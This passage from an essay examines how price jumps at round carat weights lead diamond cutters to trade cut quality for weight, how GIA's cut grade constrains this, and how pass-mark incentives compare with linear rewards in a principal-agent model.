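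Relative prices have continued to change since then. Rapaport's *Diamond Market Cautious at Start of Year* (2026) reports that in December 2025 prices held up above one carat and fell sharply below it. JCK's *Prices for Smaller Diamonds Rise in May as Inventory Tightens* reports that prices for smaller stones rose in May 2026. Neither report measures the jump at one carat, but both price changes could affect what a cutter gains by reaching a heavier band. In December 2026 the diamond trading platform IDEX was still reporting changes in asking prices by weight band.

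Cutters' choices affect the size of the price jump at a round weight, whereas a notch in Pakistan's tax schedule stayed the same size however many people avoided it. When cutters avoid 0.99 carat, stones of that weight become scarce, and bargain hunters compete for the few that exist. In the 2013 forum thread *Carat magic numbers*, NWD reports a dealer's account that demand for weights just under the marks makes the jumps smaller. A trader in Kenny's thread thought that a 0.99-carat stone with top grades for cut, polish and symmetry would cost about as much per carat as a matching 1.00-carat stone, if a buyer could find one.

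### A shop's stock is not a cutter's output

The same demand is a serious problem for the counts, which include only unsold stones. The number unsold depends on how long stones stay in stock as well as on how many arrive. If 0.99-carat stones sell quickly, a retailer could have very few of them even if cutters produce plenty.

Faster sales of 0.99-carat stones can't fully explain why Blue Nile had only 14 of them in stock against 1,022 stones of 1.00 carat. If equal numbers had arrived, the 0.99s would have had to sell 73 times as fast, taking one day on average if the 1.00s took 73. Even if the 0.99s had sold three times as fast, which is already a large difference, about 24 stones of 1.00 carat would have arrived for each one of 0.99. These calculations assume a steady flow of stones, and a retailer's stock is also a selection from what dealers offer.

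Still, there is demand for stones below the marks. The trade calls them "oversizes", a term that covers much more than near misses, including stones of 1.30 to 1.49 carats, for instance, or 2.50 to 2.99. Rapaport reports that dealers and manufacturers can sell them faster than other goods and that oversize prices fell less in the slump of 2024. Buyers get a stone that looks close to three carats at a price based on the two-carat band. The price steps at 1.50 and 3 carats grew between 2022 and 2025, and so did the premiums for stones of 1.25 to 1.49 and 2.50 to 2.99 carats over the next price band down.

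Manufacturers disagree about whether they are cutting more oversizes. India's output of polished diamonds fell by around half in the second half of 2024, so there were fewer oversizes in absolute terms. But some manufacturers told Rapaport that the share of oversizes had risen, because these stones sell quickly and at better prices relative to the list. Others said that companies still cut to the round weight if they can, because the stone brings in more money, and that buyers quickly buy the stones that fall short of it.

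Some would rather make a 2.80-carat diamond with Excellent cut, polish and symmetry than a three-carat one with worse grades. On the early 2025 list, going from 2.80 to 3.00 carats raised the value of a G, VS2 stone by about two thirds if its other grades stayed the same. Stopping at 2.80 would make financial sense only if the worse grades took away most of that gain, or if the 2.80-carat stone sold much faster or well above the list price for its band.

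## What the cutter gives up to reach the mark

A cutter who expects a 0.95-carat diamond from a piece of rough can often reach 1.00 carat by leaving the edge about 0.09 millimetres thicker. The finished stone is no wider, so it looks about the same size as a well-cut 0.95-carat diamond, but it sells as a one-carat stone.

Weight retention is the share of a rough stone's weight that remains in the polished diamond. A cutter who gets a 1.00-carat diamond out of a 2.50-carat crystal has retained 40%. Cutters usually retain more by leaving the diamond deeper than its best proportions require, and the effect on its appearance depends on where the extra depth is.

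### Where the extra weight goes

The flat facet on top of a round brilliant is called the table. The crown slopes down from the table to the girdle, a narrow band at the stone's widest part. The pavilion tapers from the girdle down to a point.

The girdle is the most efficient place to keep weight because the stone is widest there. Garry H (Cut Nut), a contributor to the diamond forum thread *Is a 1.00ct that looks like a 0.95ct diamond acceptable?*, uses 6.44 millimetres as the proper width of a 1.00-carat round. At the same proportions, a 0.95-carat stone is 6.33 millimetres wide. A diamond disc 6.33 millimetres wide and 0.09 millimetres thick weighs ten milligrams, or 0.05 carat.

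A thick girdle mainly reduces a diamond's apparent size. GIA describes a diamond with fairly standard proportions except for an extremely thick girdle. The stone is much narrower than its weight would suggest, which limits its cut grade. A buyer who never measures the stone may not notice, since diameters of 6.33 and 6.44 millimetres differ by about the thickness of a sheet of paper.

Adding the same 0.05 carat to the pavilion takes about 0.27 millimetres of extra depth, because a cone holds only a third as much as a disc of the same width and height. The sides of the pavilion, which typically slope at about 41 degrees, would have to steepen to nearly 44. At 45 degrees, opposite sides would meet at a right angle and reflect light back the way it came, so the middle of the stone would reflect the viewer's head instead of the lights around it. GIA warns that even subtle differences in pavilion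 angle can matter and that steep angles can darken the area under the table. One of its examples, a stone with a very steep pavilion and a slightly steep crown, is very dark both under the table and near the girdle.

A steeper crown also adds weight, but it isn't necessarily a fault. According to GIA, crown angles from 32 to 36 degrees generally produce bright and fiery diamonds if the table and pavilion suit them. One participant in the forum thread prefers a stone 6.30 millimetres wide with a tall crown to one 6.42 millimetres wide with a lower crown, because of how the taller stone looks in three dimensions. So a narrow stone may be well cut, because cutters can give up width for beauty as well as for weight.

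Cutters can also keep weight by tilting the half facets, the small facets that border the girdle above and below. In "painting", the cutter tilts them towards the larger main facets until the edges between them become hard to see, and in "digging out", away from the main facets and towards each other. GIA lowers the cut grade when either practice is severe, because both can change the stone's brightness and its pattern of light and dark.

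### How a cutter compares plans

Few manufacturers now have to judge all this by eye. Sarine, which sells planning equipment, describes a process that starts by scanning the rough stone for internal flaws. Software then produces many cutting plans within minutes, following the manufacturer's preferences for weight, clarity, cut and symmetry. The same stone might yield one large diamond or three smaller ones, in various shapes. Another program picks the most profitable plan, which Sarine says can raise profits by up to 5% per diamond.

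Part of the cutter's problem is purely geometric. *Inverse Graphical Method for Global Optimization and Application to Design Centering Problem* (2019) compares algorithms for fitting a chosen cut into a rough stone, using computer models of crystals with defects and irregular surfaces. A search for the largest diamond of fixed proportions is no more likely to produce a stone of 1.00 carat than one of 0.99 or 1.03.

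Round weights affect the software's choice only once it prices each plan. Rapaport compares the way prices rise with size to a badly built flight of stairs. If a program uses Rapaport's price list, it values a 1.00-carat plan much more highly than a 0.99-carat one. It will therefore favour plans that reach one carat, even if the person using it never thinks about round weights.

The crystal's shape determines how much cut quality the cutter must give up. Many diamond crystals are octahedra, shaped like two pyramids joined at the base. The faces of a regular octahedron slope at about 55 degrees from that base, much more steeply than a good pavilion. A cutter who puts the girdle near the base has spare depth but no spare width, so any extra weight has to come from making the stone deeper. A flat crystal has little depth, so the cutter might keep weight by making the diamond too wide and shallow.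 A flaw near the edge can rule out either plan. A cutter may therefore have to spoil the proportions to reach one carat, even when another crystal of the same weight would have allowed an excellent cut.

### A worse cut at a higher price

Scott and Yelowitz's estimates for Blue Nile in 2005 can be used to compare the asking prices for the two options. Suppose a crystal can yield either a 0.95-carat diamond with an ideal cut or a 1.00-carat diamond with a good cut, which ranks below ideal, and that the two have the same colour and clarity. The equation for stones near one carat uses the logarithm of price, so the effects of weight and cut can be added together. Weight is entered in steps of 0.01 carat, with 0.90 as step 1, so 0.95 is step 6 and 1.00 is step 11.

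| Difference between the stones | Calculation | Change in log price |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight | 0.021 × (11 − 6) | +0.105 |
| Slowing of the weight trend | −0.029 × (11² − 6²) ÷ 100 | −0.025 |
| Reaching one carat | | +0.100 |
| Good cut instead of ideal | | −0.098 |
| Total | | +0.082 |

A rise of 0.082 in the logarithm means the heavier, worse-cut stone sells for about 8.6% more. Without the threshold term, the total is −0.018 and the stone sells for about 1.7% less. On these figures, the price jump at one carat changes which plan pays better.

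A fair cut, which is worse than a good one, lowers the log price by 0.150. A 1.00-carat stone with a fair cut still sells for 3.1% more than the 0.95-carat stone with an ideal cut, but without the price jump at 1.00 carat it would sell for 6.7% less.

The result depends on how heavy the ideal-cut stone would have been. The next table applies the same equation to other starting weights.

| Weight of the ideal-cut stone | Good cut at 1.00 carat | Same, without the jump | Fair cut at 1.00 carat | Same, without the jump |
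|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 carat | +12.6% | +1.9% | +6.9% | −3.3% |
| 0.95 carat | +8.6% | −1.7% | +3.1% | −6.7% |
| 0.97 carat | +5.0% | −5.0% | −0.4% | −9.8% |
| 0.99 carat | +1.7% | −8.0% | −3.4% | −12.6% |

If the ideal-cut stone would weigh 0.93 carat, a good cut at 1.00 carat pays better even without the price jump at that weight. If it would weigh 0.95 carat or more, the good cut pays better only because of the jump. At 0.97 carat or more, the discount for a fair cut is large enough that cutting to that grade does not pay, even with the jump.

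A cutter whose stone would finish at 0.99 carats would rarely need to accept a cut grade of Good to reach 1.00. Adding the missing hundredth of a carat takes less than 0.02 millimetres of extra girdle thickness, which may not change the grade. Most of the loss of cut quality should therefore come from stones that need to gain several hundredths.

These figures are retail asking prices, and a cutter sells to dealers, who may value cut differently. The cut labels are the retailers' own. The rough costs the same under either plan because both start from the same crystal, but the comparison leaves out any difference in labour, in the risk of damage and in the time each diamond takes to sell.

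The equation also applies the same percentage discount to a good cut on both sides of one carat. Buyers who care mostly about owning a one-carat diamond might mind a bad cut less, which would make the sacrifice more profitable. A small error in the estimates could turn the 1.7% loss without the jump into a gain.

More recent studies suggest that the discount for a bad cut may be smaller. For *Comparative analysis and price modelling of natural and lab-grown diamonds*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 139,653 natural diamonds from Blue Nile's website in April 2025. Weight had the greatest effect on price, followed by colour and clarity, while cut had a relatively small effect. They also cite a 2016 study by Wolff of 112,155 round diamonds, in which cut had almost no influence on price.

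If buyers paid no more for a better cut, cutters would profit from keeping weight at every size, and the price jump at one carat would matter much less to the quality of the cut. But most of the natural round stones that Huang and colleagues found already had an Excellent cut, so their data are less informative about the price of a stone with a very bad cut, which a retailer may not even list.

### Weight also pays between the marks

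Cutters sacrifice cut quality for weight even where no major threshold is in reach. In dymonite's forum thread *Cut wastage*, a contributor who calls improving the average cut a personal crusade describes a real piece of rough that could have become a badly cut 0.65-carat diamond. The contributor writes that few cutters could get away with a stone that bad, but most would produce one of 0.55 to 0.58 carat, which was typical of the market at the time.

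All of these weights fall between the marks at 0.50 and 0.70 carat, but the heavier stone still has an advantage. Vaillant and Wolff estimated that price rises on average by 1.94% for each 1% of weight. At that rate, a 0.65-carat stone is worth about 25% more than a 0.58-carat one, before any discount for its cut. A cutter might give up a lot of beauty for 25%. Buyers limit this loss by refusing the worst stones, as the discount for a fair cut does near one carat.

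A badly cut one-carat diamond isn't enough to show that the threshold caused the poor cut. The same cutter might have left the stone too deep at 1.08 carats, because each extra hundredth of a carat added to its price or because the crystal was an awkward shape.

The price of uncut diamond also affects how much quality a cutter gives up. Sarine says that cutters of natural diamonds often focus on keeping weight because the rough stone is expensive, while the market for laboratory-grown diamonds often puts more value on quality and cost efficiency. If rough is cheap, a cutter who wants a one-carat diamond can start with a bigger piece and keep the proportions. Cutters could then finish just as many stones at one carat with little loss of cut quality.

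Huang and colleagues found that laboratory-grown diamonds tended to be larger and better cut than natural ones. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the two groups had different mixes of shapes. Jewellers also send only some of the more valuable laboratory-grown stones for certification, so the worst ones may be missing from the data.

### Are one-carat stones cut worse than their neighbours?

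People in the trade disagree about how many one-carat diamonds are badly cut. Garry H (Cut Nut), identified on the forum as a trade member, wrote that half the 1.00-carat diamonds listed on the site looked smaller than a 0.95-carat stone should, and that most stones were 0.1 to 0.15 millimetres narrower than they could be. He blamed a pattern in a chart he posted. Another contributor, Sergey, took this pattern to be the shortage of stones just below one carat.

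Garry H (Cut Nut) had studied many diamonds, but he also had something to promote, since he was about to add a measure of apparent size to his own cut-rating tool. That measure includes symmetry and light lost near the edge as well as width, so it can rate a stone as small even if the stone isn't narrow. He gave no comparable figure for 1.10-carat stones. If half of those also look too small for their weight, the problem is a general preference for weight.

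Sergey replied that the chart did not prove one-carat stones were badly cut. He agreed that a cutter who could make a round diamond of 0.98 or 0.99 carat would usually make one of 1.00 instead. But if the crystal allowed only a round of 0.95 to 0.98 carat, the cutter might cut a 1.00-carat oval or cushion (a square with rounded corners), because those shapes fit some crystals better.

Changing the shape would reduce the number of round stones below one carat without adding any at one carat. It can't explain the whole pattern in the 53,940 round diamonds from 2007, because the excess at and just above one carat is larger than the shortfall below it. Some of the extra stones must have another explanation, such as better planning, different rough or deeper cutting.

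The same data might show which, because *Diamonds in the rough* (Wickham, 2007) records each stone's cut label, from Fair to Ideal, and its total depth as a percentage of its width.

Published summaries of the data come close to answering the question. Saden's *Diamonds Exploration* lists the number of stones at the most common weights but does not divide them by cut. *Assignment 14*, an online exercise, divides the stones by cut and gives typical weights for each. The 1,610 Fair stones have an average weight of 1.05 carats and a median of exactly 1.00, while the 4,906 Good stones have an average of 0.85 and a median of 0.82. The median for Ideal stones is only 0.54 carat.

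The worst-cut diamonds have a median weight of exactly one carat, as we would expect if cutters accepted a worse cut to reach that weight. But the median would also fit if cutters generally protected weight more carefully in larger diamonds, where each hundredth of a carat is worth more. The selection of stones could add to the pattern, because no stone in the data costs more than $18,823. A large diamond with a bad cut may therefore be included when a similar one with a better cut was too expensive.

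No published study appears to have tested whether cut gets worse just above a round weight while holding other differences constant. Scott and Yelowitz used cut to help explain price but did not ask whether cut changed at one carat.

A first test would compare the average depth of stones at 1.00 and 1.01 carats with that of stones from 1.05 to 1.10. If cutters make stones deeper specifically to reach one carat, average depth should peak at the mark and fall soon after it. If extra weight is rewarded at every size, stones would be too deep across the whole range, with no peak at one carat. Awkward crystals would produce the same pattern unless cutters use more of them for one-carat stones.

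Stones just below one carat are a worse comparison, because they are the few that cutters did not or could not keep at one carat or more. They differ from the stones that would have had those weights if the price had risen smoothly with weight.

The effect should be large enough to detect. If 300 to 400 stones would have weighed exactly 1.00 carat without the jump, then roughly three quarters or more of the actual 1,558 are extra. Suppose each extra stone gained 0.05 carat through added depth alone. Its total depth would rise by about 1.4 percentage points if all the added weight were in the girdle, or about 4.3 if it were all in the pavilion. The average depth of all stones at 1.00 carat would then be between one and three and a half points higher than expected.

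Someone running this test would first have to clean the data, because Wickham found stones whose listed depth did not match their measurements. Total depth also doesn't show how a cutter tilted the half facets, so the test could miss some painting and digging out. But if the average depth hardly changed at one carat, most of the extra stones probably reached that weight through better planning or different rough, with little damage to their proportions.

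## What changed when laboratories graded the cut

Until January 2006, GIA graded a diamond's colour and clarity but not its cut. A round stone could be dark and far too deep and still have top grades on its report. GIA then added a cut grade for round brilliants, so a cutter who wants the best price for a one-carat stone now has to meet thresholds for both weight and cut.

The American Gem Society (AGS), an association of jewellers, graded cut before GIA did. By 1966 it had a cut grade for its members, on a scale from 0 (best) to 10, and in 1996 it opened its own laboratory. But GIA was the largest and most famous laboratory, and JCK reported before the launch that most people in the trade expected GIA's grade to matter a great deal.

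### Seven components, and the lowest one decides

GIA's researchers began by simulating how light travels through diamonds and scoring each diamond for brightness and fire (flashes of colour). In one early test, they used these two scores to sort 165 real diamonds into five classes, but only 95 (58%) landed in the class chosen by a team of experienced observers. The observers were also marking diamonds down for faults such as dark patches, so the researchers added rules to catch these. GIA eventually collected more than 70,000 observations of over 2,300 diamonds, made by manufacturers, dealers, retailers, consumers and its own staff.

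The final system has seven components: brightness, fire, scintillation (sparkle and the pattern of light and dark), weight ratio, durability, polish and symmetry. The lowest component limits the overall grade, so a stone that is Poor in brightness is Poor overall. The rule is looser for polish and symmetry, since GIA says a stone that is only Very Good in either can still have an Excellent cut.

GIA's lowest-component rule prevents a cutter from making up for a dull stone with superb durability, which averaging the components would allow. But once an awkward crystal has forced one component down to Very Good, the cutter can let brightness slip to Very Good as well without affecting the grade.

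The weight ratio measures hidden weight by comparing a stone with a standard one-carat diamond 6.55 millimetres wide. A one-carat stone only 5.7 millimetres wide weighs about 52% more than it should for its width, and looks the size of a 0.66-carat stone. GIA's researchers bought a diamond with that much excess weight on the open market. Its brightness, fire and finish would have put it in the second-highest class, but its depth and weight ratio put it in the lowest. A 0.95-carat stone made to weigh 1.00 carat at the same width has an excess of only about 11%.

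The complete system's results matched the observer team's judgments on more than 92% of diamonds, almost exactly as often as the team's members agreed among themselves. The researchers had used the team's comments to write the rules, so this was not an independent test, but they report that retailers and consumers confirmed the findings.

### Fewer dull stones with good grades

GIA said in 2026 that the number of diamonds with high colour and clarity but a poor appearance fell markedly soon after the launch. It said these stones had become hard to sell, and manufacturers quickly switched to cutting better-looking ones. This is plausible, because these were the stones whose earlier reports had most overstated their quality. But GIA is judging its own system, and it gives no figures from before and after.

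A decline could also have other causes. Owners may have sent their worst stones to less strict laboratories, in which case GIA would see fewer of them even if cutters made just as many. Buyers were learning about cut online, and manufacturers were getting better planning software.

The few outside figures suggest that more stones now earn the top grade, but they come from two groups that aren't comparable. A contributor to the forum thread *Diamond stats* (2009) cited an IDEX survey in which roughly a quarter of the round stones GIA was grading had an Excellent cut and about half were Very Good. By April 2025, most of the natural round stones that Huang and colleagues found at Blue Nile were Excellent. Blue Nile is a retailer, though, and chooses which stones to list. Even if the share did rise, cutters may have been making more beautiful diamonds, or they may have learned exactly how far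 they could compromise the cut and still earn the grade.

In the thread *Overall percentage of well cut diamonds in the world* (2010), a trader called Paul-Antwerp thought that cut quality had improved overall but that cutters were making fewer stones of the very highest quality. The trader suspected that cutters had worked out the minimum that would pass buyers' screening tools and were using the leeway it gave them.

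JCK reported that GIA had started recording the relevant measurements of every stone the year before it expected to launch the cut grade. GIA could do much to settle this question by applying the 2006 rules to those earlier stones and publishing the share in each grade, year by year.

### Room for weight inside the top grade

Retailers objected before the launch that the top grade would be too wide. Bart Marks of Rogers Jewelry told JCK that diamonds which were not equal would receive the same grade, implying that they were. GIA's researchers had published these approximate ranges for the top three classes:

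| Class | Crown angle | Pavilion angle |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 32° to 36° | 40.6° to 41.8° |
| Second | 27° to 38° | 39.8° to 42.4° |
| Third | 23° to 39° | 38.8° to 43.0° |

Not every combination of angles within the ranges qualifies, because the angles affect each other, but the ranges show which kinds of stretching the grade can prevent. If a cutter stretched a 0.95-carat stone to 1.00 carat by steepening only the pavilion, its angle would be nearly 44 degrees, too steep even for the third class.

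Smaller changes can stay within the highest class. If we treat the crown and pavilion as simple cones, a stone 6.4 millimetres wide with a typical table gains about 0.07 carat when both angles move from the shallow to the steep end of their top ranges. GIA's limit on total depth rules out the steepest combinations, but a cutter who starts near the shallow end can still add about enough weight to go from 0.95 to 1.00 carat.

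In London's 2014 forum thread *Quick question about incremental price jumps*, a dealer called Wink described what this leeway is worth. He had seen a 1.50-carat diamond priced at well over $15,000, while the same quality at 1.47 carats would cost a little over $13,000. That is about 15% more money for 2% more weight. Wink doubted that a cutter would make a 1.47-carat stone with the top AGS grade when the same rough could yield a steep, deep 1.50-carat stone that GIA would still grade Excellent. The cutter would earn more from the 1.47-carat stone only if a buyer would pay about $2,000 extra for its beauty. Wink was comparing prices and had not measured two actual stones, but his reasoning is sound if buyers treat all Excellent stones alike.

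PriceScope's *Lab-Grown Diamond Prices* (2025) compares a 1.19-carat and a 1.28-carat stone, both graded Excellent by GIA. On the AGS scale the lighter one scored 0, the best possible, and the heavier one, with a pavilion angle of 41.4 degrees, scored 2. A critic chose these stones to make a point, so they show that such a difference can occur but not how often. PriceScope also suggests that GIA may have gone wrong when its computer predictions matched observers only 58% of the time. That criticism is weaker, because the 58% comes from a test of only brightness and fire, before the researchers added the other components.

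The leeway that critics complain about in GIA's top grade is partly deliberate, and GIA had two reasons for it. First, its observers could consistently tell apart five levels of quality, but within a level they preferred different stones, and their preferences varied by region. A narrower top grade might have rewarded one style of diamond over others that people liked just as much. Second, a wider range lets manufacturers keep more of the rough.

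These reasons justify a wide grade only to the extent that the stones in it look different from one another, not worse. If most buyers would choose Wink's 1.47-carat stone over the 1.50 without knowing the weights, taste doesn't explain why both are graded Excellent. A blind comparison of stones from the middle and the deep edge of the range would help settle the dispute.

### Do stones gather at the edge of Excellent?

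Some cutters have certainly aimed for the limit of a grade. According to Rapaport's *Trick of the Trade* (December 2019), GIA allows an Excellent stone a total depth of up to 63% of its width, calculated by adding the heights of the crown, girdle and pavilion. Earlier that year, its graders had begun to see round stones with tiny extra facets where the girdle meets the pavilion. These facets belonged to none of the three parts, so the sum left out their height and understated the stone's depth.

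A contributor to the forum thread *Cheaper is not always worse more expensive is not always better* gave an example in which both the weight and cut-grade thresholds mattered. Someone took a 5.14-carat diamond with a Very Good cut, recut the crown and added extra facets. The diamond lost 2.5% of its weight but, at 5.01 carats, was still above five carats, and its cut was now graded Excellent.

GIA responded by classifying such stones as "round modified brilliants", which don't receive a cut grade, and by changing how its instruments measure them. The same contributor wrote that the new label lowered a stone's price to half the Rapaport list price.

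Rapaport also found about 37,000 diamonds on its trading platform that had an Excellent grade and a depth of 63.1% to 65%. Many may have qualified legitimately, because GIA grades on a calculated depth, which rounding can make lower than the measured depth. In *GIA tricked & cheated*, Garry H (Cut Nut) posted a report from December 2019 for a stone whose measurements implied a depth of 63.97%. When another contributor entered its rounded proportions into GIA's online estimator, it gave a depth of 63% and a grade of Excellent. At that stone's width, the difference is about 0.06 millimetres, or 0.01 to 0.03 carat depending on where the extra depth is. That could be enough to bring a 0.99-carat stone up to one carat.

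None of this shows bunching in the economists' sense. The 37,000 stones lie above the nominal limit, and Rapaport gave no count of those just below it. A proper test would count the stones at each tenth of a percentage point of depth, as GIA calculates it for grading, and look for a cluster just below 63%.

Economists might not have to guess the expected distribution for this threshold, as they do for the one at one carat. JCK's *GIA to Ideal Cutters* reports that GIA's researchers checked their early work against an archive of 67,621 graded diamonds. Cutters finished those stones before the cut grade existed, so they had no reason to aim for its limits. If the cluster of stones just below 63% appears only after 2006, the grade probably caused it.

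Depth is only one way to lose an Excellent grade, however. A cutter might stop at the steepest permitted pavilion angle while the total depth is still 62%. GIA has a database of grades for more than 38.5 million combinations of proportions, so it could calculate how much more weight each stone could have kept without losing its grade. If an unusual number of stones could have kept almost no more, that would be good evidence that cutters work to the limit. The stones might cluster slightly inside it, since cutters can't predict the grade perfectly. The online estimator uses six rounded proportions, while the laboratory takes more than 100 measurements, according to GIA. A careful cutter would leave a margin, as many seem to do with weight by finishing at 1.01 carats.

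### Ovals, pears and marquises

GIA still does not give an overall cut grade to fancy shapes, the trade's term for any shape other than round. It grades only their polish and symmetry, according to Diamond World's *GIA to Introduce Cut Grades for Select Fancy-Shaped Diamonds in 2027* (2026). Fancy shapes could therefore serve as a comparison group. If the 2006 grade restrained cutters, the cut of round stones should have improved relative to that of ovals after that year, most clearly just above round-number carat weights.

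Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and it could exaggerate the benefit of the cut grade. If the grade encouraged cutters to turn awkward crystals into ovals, rounds would have improved partly because fewer were cut from those crystals, and ovals might have got worse.

Fancy shapes are also much harder to grade. GIA describes a round brilliant with six main proportions, but a simple oval takes 18 and a simple pear 35, far too many to list every combination in a table. People disagree more about what looks good, too. In GIA's tests, observers consistently disliked stones with areas they could see straight through, but they were divided over the "bow tie", a dark band across the middle, and "crushed ice", a pattern of many tiny sparkles.

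Other laboratories already grade the cut of fancy shapes. The International Gemological Institute (IGI) began grading nine of them in 2022, using proportions and a visual check, according to National Jeweler's *IGI Now Providing Cut Grades for Fancy Shapes* (2022). National Jeweler's *GCAL By Sarine Expands 8X to 2 More Fancy Shapes* (2024) reports that GCAL by Sarine extended its premium cut grade to pears and marquises in 2024, bringing the number of fancy shapes it covers to four.

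GIA has been slower, although fancy shapes rose from less than a quarter of its submissions to nearly a third in 2022. Its chief laboratory officer, Tom Moses, said at a trade event covered by JewelleryNet (2025) that GIA would start introducing the parameters in 2026 and launch the system in 2027. In June 2026, GIA confirmed a 2027 launch for marquises, ovals and pears but said it would not release further details until early that year, according to Rapaport's *GIA to Launch Cut Grade for Select Fancy Shapes in 2027* (2026).

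The launch will give researchers another chance to measure the effect of a cut grade. They could record the proportions of ovals, pears and marquises beforehand, then compare later changes with changes in shapes that GIA leaves ungraded. IGI already grades some of those other shapes, so the comparison would show the effect of adding GIA's grade rather than of grading cut for the first time.

### What another threshold can repair

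A cut grade discourages stretching only if a lower grade costs the cutter more than the extra weight brings in. At Wink's prices, a lower grade would have to reduce the price by at least 13% to cancel the gain from reaching 1.50 carats. Scott and Yelowitz's estimates for stones near one carat in 2005 imply a discount of about 9% for a good cut and 14% for a fair one, compared with ideal. If similar discounts applied at 1.50 carats, the prospect of a good grade wouldn't deter the cutter, and the prospect of a fair one barely would.

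Within the top grade there is no such discount, unless buyers look beyond the grade. One remedy is to add a stricter grade above it. GIA acquired the AGS laboratory's technology at the end of 2022 and now offers an "AGS Ideal" report alongside its own. This gives cutters a reason to do better than Excellent, but it also gives them another threshold to aim for. A continuous score for cut would have no threshold, but GIA's observers could reliably distinguish only five levels, so buyers might pay for differences they can't see.

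A stricter grade or a finer score does not help with qualities that the laboratory leaves out. GIA's grade for round stones mainly describes how they look face-up and still, but people wear diamonds on moving hands. GIA's researchers now acknowledge that some diamonds that look excellent face-up quickly turn dull when tilted.

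## When a pass mark lowers unmeasured quality and when it does not

GIA's cut grade can make diamonds duller in motion if the proportions that earn an Excellent don't also keep a tilted stone bright. The cutter then has to choose between the grade and brightness in motion, and the grade brings in more money. If the same proportions achieve both, the grade improves brightness in motion as well as the quality it measures.

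Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out a general version of this problem, in which an employer pays somebody to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Pay for a measured task makes the person work harder at it and also changes how they divide their attention. One of the paper's examples is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to teach the basic skills tested. The opponents thought a fixed salary would do less damage.

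Either side could be right. Basic and higher-order skills are substitutes if effort on one makes the other more costly to teach, and complements if it makes the other easier. Suppose an extra unit of effort on basic skills is worth B₁ to the school and an extra unit on higher-order skills is worth B₂. Suppose also that for each unit teachers add to basic skills, they take d units away from higher-order skills. If the test measures basic skills perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

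best bonus per unit of basic skills = B₁ − d × B₂

With invented values of $10 for B₁ and $20 for B₂, the best bonus is $4 if d is 0.3 and nothing if d is 0.5. When the skills are complements, teachers who do more of one also do more of the other, so d is negative. If d is −0.3, the best bonus is $16, more than the basic skills are worth by themselves. If scores are noisy and teachers dislike uncertain pay, the best bonus is closer to zero.

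The formula assumes that teachers would teach some higher-order skills without any bonus. If they wouldn't, the school would have nothing to lose by rewarding the test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used a more extreme version to explain why people who remodel their homes rarely offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such bonuses, probably because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. The home builder in the model is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed price and doesn't mind how to spend them, so any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to spend them all on speed. If the job is worthless without some care, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus for speed.

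A builder who takes pride in careful work would give up only some of it, so the extreme result depends on the builder being indifferent to it. An employer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. That could work for basic and advanced lessons, but not for diamonds, because a stone's weight and the quality of its cut can't be assigned to different cutters.

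These rewards have no threshold, and the bonus grows steadily with the measured result. People still neglect the unmeasured task if it competes with the measured one for their effort. A pass mark changes who neglects the unmeasured task and by how much.

### A pass mark at five

Suppose that agents each have a fixed resource, a, which could be time, money or rough diamond. They split it between a scored quality, m, and an unscored quality, u, so m + u = a. They care about both, and the value they get is

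ln m + ln u

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of a quality is therefore worth less than the one before, and without any outside reward the agents split their resource evenly. An agent with 8 units puts 4 into each quality.

Now offer a prize worth 0.3 to everyone whose m is at least 5. Agents with 10 units or more already qualify and change nothing. The others can qualify only by taking something from u. The marginal buncher, who gains exactly as much from the prize as it costs to reach, satisfies

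ln 5 + ln(a − 5) + 0.3 = 2 × ln(a ÷ 2)

which gives an a of about 6.63. This agent would have had a u of 3.31 and cuts it to 1.63, losing about half. Everyone between 6.63 and 10 stops at exactly 5, because a further unit of m would earn no more prize money and would cost more in u than it is worth. Agents with less than 6.63 ignore the prize.

Compare this with a linear bonus that pays 0.1 for every unit of m.

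| Resource (a) | u without a reward | u with the pass mark | u with the linear bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| 6.63 | 3.31 | 1.63 | 2.78 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 4.34 |

The pass mark lowers u most for the weakest agents who can still reach it, and not at all for the strong ones. The linear bonus lowers u for everyone, and most for the strongest. An agent with 12 units keeps a u of 6 under the pass mark but drops to 4.34 under the bonus. Some of the agents who bunch also keep a higher u under the pass mark, because above about 8.33 units, reaching the mark of 5 lowers u less than the bonus does.

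The table is a little unfair to the linear bonus because the bonus is the larger reward. The agent with 12 units receives 0.77 from it, compared with 0.3 from the prize. A fairer comparison spreads agents evenly from 4 to 14 units and sets the bonus at only about 0.026 per unit, so that it adds the same total to m as the pass mark does. Since m and u share a fixed resource, the two rules then also take the same total from u. Under the pass mark, about a third of the agents bear the whole loss, and the weakest of them loses 1.69. Under the smaller bonus, that agent loses 0.14, while the agent with 12 units loses 0.46 instead of nothing.

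So a pass mark concentrates the harm near the line, while a linear reward spreads it. Which is worse depends on whether people can avoid the bad results. A diamond buyer can pass over the few stones that cutters have shaped badly to reach a round weight. A patient whom an ambulance takes to the nearest hospital can't choose, and may be worse off if a few hospitals are terrible than if all of them are slightly worse.

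A bigger prize makes bunching worthwhile for those with fewer units. If the prize is worth 0.6, the marginal buncher has only 5.98 units and cuts unmeasured quality, u, from 2.99 to 0.98.

But the damage also depends on the resource being fixed. If the agent with 8 units finds one more to win the prize, m can rise to 5 while u stays at 4. With two more, u also rises to 5. The model also leaves out cases where m directly helps u, as when a pupil who reads fluently finds it easier to think about a difficult text. A pass mark can therefore improve the quality it does not measure if it leads people to put in extra effort or do something useful that they had been neglecting.

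### The pupils a school can get over the line

Under the No Child Left Behind Act, an American law from 2001, officials judged schools by the share of their pupils who reached a set standard in reading and maths. A pupil who moved from just below the standard to just above it raised that share, but one who learned a lot and remained below it did not. The school therefore faced a separate threshold for each pupil, and teachers had limited attention to divide among them.

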